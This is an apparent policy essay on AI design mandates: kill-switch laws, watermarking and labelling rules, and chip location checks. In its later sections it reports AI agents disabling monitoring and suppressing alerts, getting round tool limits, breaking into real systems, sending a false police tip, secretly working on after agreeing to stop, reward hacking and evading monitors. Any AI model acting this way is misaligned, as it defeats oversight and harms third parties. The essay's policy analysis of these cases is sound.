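Even a law that clearly covered the breach would have helped only after someone noticed it. Lieu writes that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI over the breach in November, notes that the company later found its internal agents could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. OpenAI replied that it has since strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified.

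### California's second attempt

California nearly had a shutdown law two years earlier. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models, before they began training, to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies held by others. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill also required risk assessments and outside audits. Scott Wiener, who also wrote the speed governor bill, wrote SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

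Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom revived parts of SB 1047 in September 2026, after a summer of incidents. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* required a state agency to report by 16 November on whether a kill switch, verified on an ongoing basis by an independent organisation, was technically feasible and likely to work, but it did not impose one.

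The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to prepare verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power when a company refused to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers would also have to show that they could shut a model down, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

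The demonstration improves on the federal bill, but its value would depend on who judged it. Volkswagen's cars passed official tests for years because the company knew exactly what the tests involved. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has a further advantage. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The recommendations therefore call for the state to license auditors, and suggest that it consider assigning them to companies.

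None of this is legally binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Who should be able to order a shutdown

A developer has less reason to stop a model that is making money while harming strangers than one that is attacking the developer itself, particularly if competitors keep theirs running. Supporters of the federal bill argue that no existing law guarantees that a company can shut its system down, and a company that already can would spend little to comply. The idea also has bipartisan support. The bill's other sponsor is a Republican, and when President Trump was asked in April whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, he said "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill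 switch’* (2026).

The June order is another argument for a statute. In an article summarised by Small Wars Journal, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the order showed the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. The Kill Switch Act would at least name the triggers, require consultation and allow an appeal. But it would leave export controls in place, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could still use those instead.

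A mistaken shutdown would affect every customer at once, including any hospital or power company that relied on the model, whereas a faulty breath sensor strands one driver. Americans lost access under the same order, although it did not apply to them. The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round one model's safeguards. If companies kept an earlier version ready, falling back to it would reduce the harm from a mistaken shutdown.

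In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. The federal bill specifies who, but is much vaguer about when. A coding agent that is told to make a program pass its tests, and rewrites the tests instead, has arguably pursued a goal its operator did not intend. If a company's agents carried out 100 million tasks a day and did something like this once in every 100,000 tasks, the company would have 1,000 incidents to report each day, and DHS would have legal grounds for an order at any time.

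An administration could also abuse such broad grounds to target a company it disliked. The requirement that an order be proportionate and the appeals court offer some protection. But an order would have no expiry date, and the information companies gave DHS would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. DHS would have to report each order to Congress, so shutdowns would be less hidden than Britain's secret notice to Apple, but the public might never see the evidence. Requiring a judge to renew any order after a few days would be a simple safeguard.

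The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its operators out. A software control on the same servers could well fail then, and staff would have to cut the power or the network connection. Hackers could also attack a switch, as they did the wiretap function in Greece. The federal bill limits this danger by leaving the controls with the company, so DHS would send the company an order rather than send a signal to its machines.

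### Marks on what AI produces

Shutting down a model does not remove the pictures, recordings and text it has already produced. Labelling laws are meant to help people recognise this material as AI-generated, and they rely on three kinds of mark.

A *visible label*, such as a caption or a spoken notice, needs no special equipment to detect, but anyone can cut it out. *Metadata* is information stored in the file alongside the content, which can include the tool used and the date. Under the main industry standard, Content Credentials, it carries a digital signature, so software can detect whether someone has altered it, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A *watermark* is hidden in the content itself. It can survive a screenshot, but it usually carries less information than metadata.

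Text seems to have no room for a watermark, but a language model often has several good choices for the next word. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way to use this freedom:

1. Before choosing each word, the program combines the previous word with a secret key to produce a random-looking number.
2. The number divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
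3. The program slightly raises the model's score for every green word, then lets the model choose as usual.

Where "big" and "large" would do equally well, the model will tend to pick whichever is green. Where only one word makes sense, it will pick that word whatever its colour. (Models really work with tokens, which may be parts of words, but this doesn't affect the principle.)

To test a text, a detector with the key recreates the lists and counts the green words. If the lists are equal in size, about half the words in unmarked text will be green by chance. For a text of *T* words with *G* green ones, the detector calculates

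z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which measures how far the count is above chance. If 140 of 200 words are green, *z* is 40/7.07, or about 5.7, and an unmarked text would score that high about once in 130 million times. With 14 green words out of 20, the proportion is the same, but about 6% of unmarked texts would do as well. Short messages are therefore hard to check.

Editing weakens the mark. The colour of a word depends on the word before it, so replacing one word can change both its own colour and that of the next word. The table assumes that someone replaces random words in the 200-word text.

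| Share of words replaced | Green words expected | Unmarked texts that would score as high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 1 in 130 million |
| A quarter | about 123 | about 1 in 1,400 |
| Half | 110 | about 1 in 11 |

A university that checked a million honest essays and accepted the middle row as proof would accuse about 700 innocent students. Longer texts make such errors much less likely. If half the words in a 2,000-word text were replaced, its score would occur by chance only about once in 230,000 times. A later study by the same research group found that the detector could recognise text that people had heavily paraphrased after about 800 tokens on average, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

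The method still depends on cooperation. Each developer has its own key, so a detector for one company's model cannot recognise another's text. And anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the step that adds the watermark.

### Three labelling laws

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The marks must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". People who use AI professionally to make a deepfake (a realistic imitation of a real person, place or event) must disclose that it was made with AI. They must do the same for AI text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

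China's rules cover platforms as well as the services that generate content. Those services must add visible labels and metadata, and platforms must check the files users upload. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if it finds the metadata, as possibly AI-generated if it finds none but the user says the post is AI-generated, and as suspected if it detects other signs. The rules also forbid removing or forging labels and supplying tools to do so, which makes them an anti-circumvention law.

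California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in generated pictures, video and audio, give users the option of adding a visible one, and provide a free tool that detects content made by their generators.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required | Required |
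| Visible label | For deepfakes and some text | Required where content could mislead | Optional for the user |
| Platforms must check uploads | Not under Article 50 | Yes | From January 2027 |
| In force | August 2026 | September 2025 | August 2026 |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Under existing internet laws | $5,000 per violation per day |

In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable mark, so the duty has only just begun for most of them. China has had more time to enforce its rules. In February 2026 its internet regulator announced action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over 540,000 items for missing labels. The authorities are active, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these numbers without knowing how much unlabelled material remained.

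### How many marks reach the viewer

Few image generators would have met the European duty before it began. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used generators and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% had visible labels for deepfakes. The law may have raised these figures since. Most large developers had already adopted some kind of mark, so the share of images that carried one may have been higher than the share of generators that added one.

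Marks then have to survive when content is posted online. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight social platforms. The file carried Content Credentials, but only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it did so in a description they had to open. That test used only one video, but in a larger audit the same year, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on several large platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them correctly.

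In both tests, the marks failed without anyone attacking them, because the platforms discarded the metadata or did not act on it. Several had publicly promised to label such material. A platform gains little from telling people that a popular video is fake, so requiring platforms to check uploads, as China does and California soon will, may help viewers more than better marking technology would.

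Watermarks withstand reposting better than metadata but can fail against a deliberate attack. The attack in *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) alters the fine patterns in pictures where watermarks must be embedded, without needing the key or access to the detector. It left even the most robust watermark tested detectable in only 43% of pictures. Most people sharing a harmless picture will leave the watermark in place, but someone who wants to pass off a fake as real has a strong motive to use such a tool.

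Labels are therefore most likely to be missing from the most harmful fakes. As viewers get used to seeing labels on AI pictures, they may also become more likely to believe pictures without them. A platform could reduce this risk by treating unmarked pictures as of unknown origin, and by showing where a genuine photograph came from when the camera has signed the file. From 2028, California will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer such a signature.

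## Location checks in AI chips

Advanced AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, so they are much harder to copy than pictures or open-weight models. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers evade the restrictions, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to detect smuggling. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, already offers its customers location-checking software. Some researchers want to go further and build chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed.

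### How the chips reach China

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual smuggling route. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia. Smugglers then relabel them and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. A 2025 Financial Times investigation found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has too few resources to trace these shipments.

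Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

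Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities are investigating for smuggling. Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Both statements could be true even if Nvidia had missed obvious warning signs.

### Timing a chip's reply

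Satellite positioning does not work well for locating AI chips, because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. A popular alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted "landmark" server in a known place. The chip must also contain a secret key.

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
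3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which proves which chip replied.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so

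distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A circle of that radius around Kuala Lumpur does not reach mainland China. If smugglers had moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, its reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. A circle of the same size around Bangkok includes a strip of southern China, so a server there would have to require a faster reply. A strict check would also allow for radio and laser links, which carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second. A 10-millisecond reply would then show only that the chip was within 1,500 km of the server.

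The method can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. Indirect cables, busy networks and the signing all add delay, so a slow reply may come from a nearby chip. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes some false alarms. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or running in an offline data centre in China. An inspector would know which customer to visit but not where the chip was.

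The check also depends on the key staying in the chip. If a smuggler extracted it, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China. If each chip has its own key, extracting one would do less damage than the leak that defeated DVD encryption, because someone smuggling 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys. But a flaw in the software that all the chips share might expose all the keys at once.

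A location check also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will still pass the check. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said there had been reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In November 2026 the Commerce Department responded by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to those three countries, as well as Indonesia and Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

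Location checks would be cheap. IAPS estimates that they would need 100 to 500 new servers and a software update. The servers would cost about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, and the update would cost less than $1 million. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips using servers rented from Google, so the checks may not need many new servers.

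### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. As introduced, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. It would also have required exporters to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism. Transformer points out that the bill did not require a kill switch or a backdoor.

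In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and only with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The mechanism could be hardware or software in the chip, or "periodic on-site audits" of the buyer.

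The committee's version may therefore not be a design mandate, since Nvidia would not have to change its chips if the Commerce Department chose audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that the inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. A company that knew the date could borrow chips to fill its empty racks.

The bill was not law at the start of December 2026. Its best chance is probably the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) listed the chip bill on 12 November as one of three chip security bills that might go into the Senate's version. However, the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's over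 the war in Iran, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Rehman wrote in mid-November that the final text was due in December.

### The argument over location checks

Supporters say that export controls achieve little if nobody can tell where the chips are. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for the government to explore location verification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that honest buyers could also use the checks to prove cheaply that they still have their chips, which might spare some countries from wider export controls.

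The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that they could of course do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm the account. A working demonstration and Nvidia's own product make it hard to argue that a basic check is infeasible. The industry can argue more convincingly that nobody has tested one against determined smugglers.

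Nvidia's larger worry is that foreign customers won't trust chips that an American law requires to report on them. Chinese officials questioned the security of its chips in 2025, which gave it some reason for concern. Nvidia replied that the chips had no kill switches or backdoors and that adding either would be a bad idea. If other governments shared China's suspicion, they might buy from Huawei, although Huawei's chips were still well behind Nvidia's.

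A delay check is a much smaller intrusion than Clipper's spare keys or the wiretap systems that attracted Salt Typhoon. The check reveals which chip replied and roughly how far away it is, but does not let the server read the chip's data or stop it working. A list of where thousands of valuable chips are would still interest thieves and spies. Customers would also have to trust that the added software did nothing else, which would be easier if outside experts could inspect it.

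Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, argued in 2025 that location checks make sense only if the American government wants to limit China's access to chips. That was in doubt because the government had begun relaxing some of its controls. The new export licences suggest that it has since become stricter again.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers can use to monitor the condition of their chips and verify the chips' identity and location. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool is free, and its being open source partly addresses the worry about hidden functions.

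On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified, NVIDIA said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It also said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre chips. That is not many, since O'Gara and colleagues note that a leading developer may use more than 100,000 chips to train a single model.

Nvidia can enforce the rule by refusing to supply companies that ignore it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to become official partners. The threat of losing supply should work on companies that want to buy more chips later, but not on shell companies that plan to disappear after a purchase. Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) reports that a separate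 Nvidia rule addresses remote use by requiring foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

Unlike a law, Nvidia's rule binds only its customers, and Nvidia can drop it when political pressure eases. The company also earns money on chips that end up in China, so it has less reason than the government to look hard for missing chips.

### Licences that expire

A smuggled chip that does not respond to a location check still works. O'Gara and colleagues describe a stronger control, in which a chip runs only while it has a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains one design, by James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. Each licence allows the chip a set amount of computing, after which it needs a new one. The chip checks the licence's digital signature itself, so it doesn't have to be online.

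Petrie would spread this check across as many as 10,000 small blocks on the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, yet all the blocks together would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. However, the blocks would be physically exposed. Another design puts one supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters that chips already use to measure their work, but Ansari thinks these would be the easiest to defeat.

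Other proposals would stop a chip after a fixed amount of computing, or limit how many chips can be connected at high speed, because training the largest models takes thousands of them working together. Ansari rates such mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative.

| Control | What it could do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
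| Delay-based location check | Show that a chip is within a certain distance | Demonstrated on H100s; IAPS thinks it could be in use in as little as six months |
| Recognising AI training from a data centre's power and network use | Alert a cloud company or regulator to large training runs | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if it tries to hide them (Ansari) |
| Metering inside the chip | Count computations and support a cap | Requires research and development (Ansari) |
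| Expiring licences | Stop a chip that nobody has authorised | Among the least mature, like other enforcement built into hardware (Ansari) |
| Limits on connections between chips | Prevent unauthorised large clusters | Open research questions remain (O'Gara and colleagues) |

Ansari argues that these controls need not be impossible to defeat, provided tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in international nuclear inspections. This standard is sensible for countries that admit inspectors, but it would do little about a smuggled chip in a data centre that inspectors are not allowed to enter.

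The fear of a kill switch is much more reasonable for licences than for location checks. Whoever issued the licences could disable a foreign hospital's computers by refusing to renew their licences, and a thief who stole the signing key could license any number of smuggled chips. Shorter licences would stop smuggled chips sooner but make a failure at the licensing office more disruptive. Suppose licences last 90 days, come up for renewal evenly through the year and cannot be renewed early. If the licensing office failed for a week, about 8% of chips would stop. With seven-day licences, all of them would stop by the end of that week, but a smuggled chip would also stop within a week instead of running for up to three months.

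### Chips already sold

Most design mandates take effect slowly because products already in use are replaced slowly, but this may be less of a problem for location checks. Petrie says Nvidia's documents show that its processors already contain the necessary key, so a software update could add the check to some chips that customers already have. But the owner has to install the update, and a company using smuggled chips in China would have no reason to.

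Most licensing designs need new circuits, which updates cannot add to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that these circuits would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough to be useful. If chip companies started now, the circuits would reach that point between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would keep working without a licence in the meantime, and smugglers might be able to charge more for them once new chips could expire.

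## How far the comparison with AI holds

People who doubt that AI mandates will work can point to many older mandates that users evaded, makers cheated on or legislators repealed. Their argument from history has three premises:

1. Design mandates have tended to fail when somebody gained by defeating the constraint, a method of defeating it could spread, and the authorities could not check products in use.
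2. Mandates for AI meet these conditions.
3. AI does not differ from older products in any way that would change the result.

If all three are true, AI mandates will probably fail too. But "fail" can mean several things. The seat-belt interlock more than doubled belt use, yet Congress repealed it. The V-chip requirement has survived, but few parents use the chip. Diesel exhaust controls achieved most of the emissions reduction they could have, even though some owners removed them. An AI mandate that some people evade may likewise be worth having.

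### What famous cases can show

Famous mandates are a poor guide to how often mandates fail, because failures attract more attention than successes. Suppose legislatures have passed 100 design mandates and 20 failed. If 80% of the failures became famous but only 10% of the successes did, someone who studied the famous ones would find 16 failures and 8 successes, and might conclude that two-thirds of mandates fail, when only a fifth did.

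This bias weakens the claim about conditions less. Suppose users would gain by defeating 35 of the 100 mandates, including 15 of the 20 that failed.

| | Failures among all 100 | Failures among the 24 famous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Users gained by defeating it | 15 of 35 (43%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Users did not gain | 5 of 65 (8%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The famous cases greatly exaggerate how often mandates fail, both when users gain by defeating them and when they don't, but they still show correctly that the danger is greater when users gain. That comparison would be less reliable if a case's fame also depended on whether users objected. For example, a mandate that failed because everybody forgot about it may be missing from the record, which would make users' resistance look more important than it is. The history is therefore decent evidence about what endangers a mandate, but very weak evidence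 about how likely a new one is to fail.

### Which AI controls meet the conditions

AI controls differ a good deal in how well they fit the second premise.

| Control | Who gains by defeating it | Can one method spread? | Can an authority check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown control on a hosted model | The developer, if a shutdown would cost it revenue | Not easily, since each company runs its own systems | Yes, with unannounced tests |
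| Label on generated content | Anyone passing off a fake as real | Yes, through removal tools | Partly, since unmarked content may be genuine |
| Location check in a chip | Smugglers and their customers | Only if many chips share a flaw | Partly, since a silent chip may be smuggled or just broken |
| Refusals built into an open-weight model | Users who want forbidden help | Yes, through altered copies | Hardly at all |

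Labels on AI output and refusals built into open-weight models look much like copy protection, so its history gives good reason to expect determined people to defeat them. A shutdown control on a hosted model is more like a car maker's emissions control, because the main risk is that the company will neglect it or cheat.

### Models on a company's own servers

When a car maker finds a fault, it has to persuade owners to bring their cars in. A company that hosts a model can change it on its own computers, and customers get the new version without doing anything. In the first section's formula, the share of units fitted can therefore reach 100% in days instead of twenty years, and customers cannot disconnect a control that runs on the company's computers.

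Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the June 2026 export-control order showed how fast a company can withdraw a model. Fable 5 had been out for only days, according to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026). But the withdrawal affected only one company's products. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic objected that the software flaws at issue were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order did little to hinder attackers.

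Hosting a model also leaves transcripts of what it wrote and did. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. According to its September assessment, Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found no other case as serious.

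No car regulator could look back over 481 million journeys. But the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, so records help only if somebody searches the right ones. Blocking an action as it happens is better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment or tries to escape it, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

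Inspection is also more practical because few companies train the strongest models. O'Gara and colleagues, writing after a 2024 workshop, counted "only a handful", each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The leading companies have also shown they can coordinate. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), they signed a joint letter about pacing development, and OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some releases and paused some training, though neither company stopped. But companies can still be dishonest in an industry with few makers, as the truck-engine settlement of 1998 showed.

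### Copies that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot see what they do with it, update their copies or take them back. Users can also remove the model's built-in refusals and, as with films, one altered copy can be shared with everybody. Refrigerators with dangerous latches eventually wore out and were scrapped, but a file does not wear out, so an unsafe model goes out of use only when people prefer another.

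The cost of running large models gives some protection, but that cost is falling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people could run compressed versions of some on home computers.

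How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it said rivalled leading hosted systems at a fraction of the cost. The obvious comparison was OpenAI's o1, which had been released in preview four months earlier. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. A safeguard that works only on hosted models will therefore usually only delay public access to a dangerous capability. A few months could still be valuable, for instance if software companies use them to fix flaws that an AI system could exploit.

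People who alter these models are also hard to regulate. Under EU guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that a change can remove safeguards and still be too small to count as significant.

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative could drive users to places where nobody can monitor them. One piece of evidence is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey shows that people ignore bans at work, but not that a law would drive dangerous users elsewhere. The worry is still reasonable, because strict controls on hosted models give the people they are meant to stop the strongest reason to switch to open-weight ones.

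### When the product gets round the rule

Users, makers or outsiders defeat the constraints on older products. When a failed breath test stops a car from starting, the car itself does nothing to get round the block. Volkswagen's software evaded a rule only because people had written it to do so. An AI agent, however, can find a way round a restriction without being told to, because the restriction keeps it from finishing its task.

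Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

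The link-shortening case is clearly circumvention, since the model found a way past the limits Anthropic had put on the tool. The best-known case, a false tip to the Philadelphia police, is less clear. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, buy things or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page gave none.

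That was harmful, but the instructions had a gap. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. Central monitoring was slow here too. American authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

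Anthropic says the four kinds of action had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins, but it still cut off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). The examples in the October report, which the company selected from its own tests and internal use, show that such actions happen, but not how often they happen among customers.

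Two figures give some idea of how often AI models exceed their limits, but they are very far apart. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. But in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had set a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, so the 21% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Even a very low rate per response can add up, because an agent may need many responses to finish a task. If each response carried an independent risk of 0.01%, a task that took 1,000 responses would have about a 10% chance of including at least one circumvention.

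A simulation described by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) bears more directly on orders to stop. Claude played an assistant called Atlas, which found conflicting safety results for a new model and emailed a fictional chief executive about them. He replied that he had seen the evidence and would proceed. Atlas wrote that it respected his decision, then secretly kept working. The result doesn't show how agents normally behave, because the scenario was designed to create this conflict and the model's instructions included doing the right thing "even when it's hard", but it does show that a model's written agreement to stop doesn't prove it has stopped.

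### Tests that may mislead

An official who tests an AI system assumes that it will behave in much the same way outside the test, but Anthropic's September assessment gives reasons to doubt this. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its environment as simulated.

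Anthropic at first accepted that explanation, then found evidence against it. Researchers edited what the model had seen and restarted it from points in the transcript. Clearer signs that the systems were real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence on its own were much more likely to judge it real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

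The company then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the result cannot show what they would do to a real company.

Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner when their software detected a test. An AI model may instead behave worse in a test because it treats the consequences as unreal. An inspector who does not know what the model has inferred cannot tell whether the test makes it look safer or more dangerous than it is. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

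Training can add to the problem through reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grading to score well without doing the task properly. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model trained in real coding environments began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to. The researchers had deliberately given the model information about ways to cheat, so the experiment shows what reward hacking can lead to but doesn't show that models on sale behave this way.

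Controls outside the model look more dependable. In Anthropic's later checks, its new live monitors reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the break-ins. Monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic tested its monitors on known incidents, which are easier to catch than new ones. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with each other, pursued goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight. Still, a mandate would be safer if it required barriers that do not depend on the model's account of its actions. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

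### Whether to wait

Some critics oppose technology-specific laws in general. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that legislators cannot know enough about a fast-changing technology to write good rules for it. In Dickinson's view, the rules soon become outdated but are hard to repeal, and large companies shape them because legislators rely on those companies for expertise. Dickinson would usually leave new technology to general law, such as negligence and fraud law, which courts can adapt case by case.

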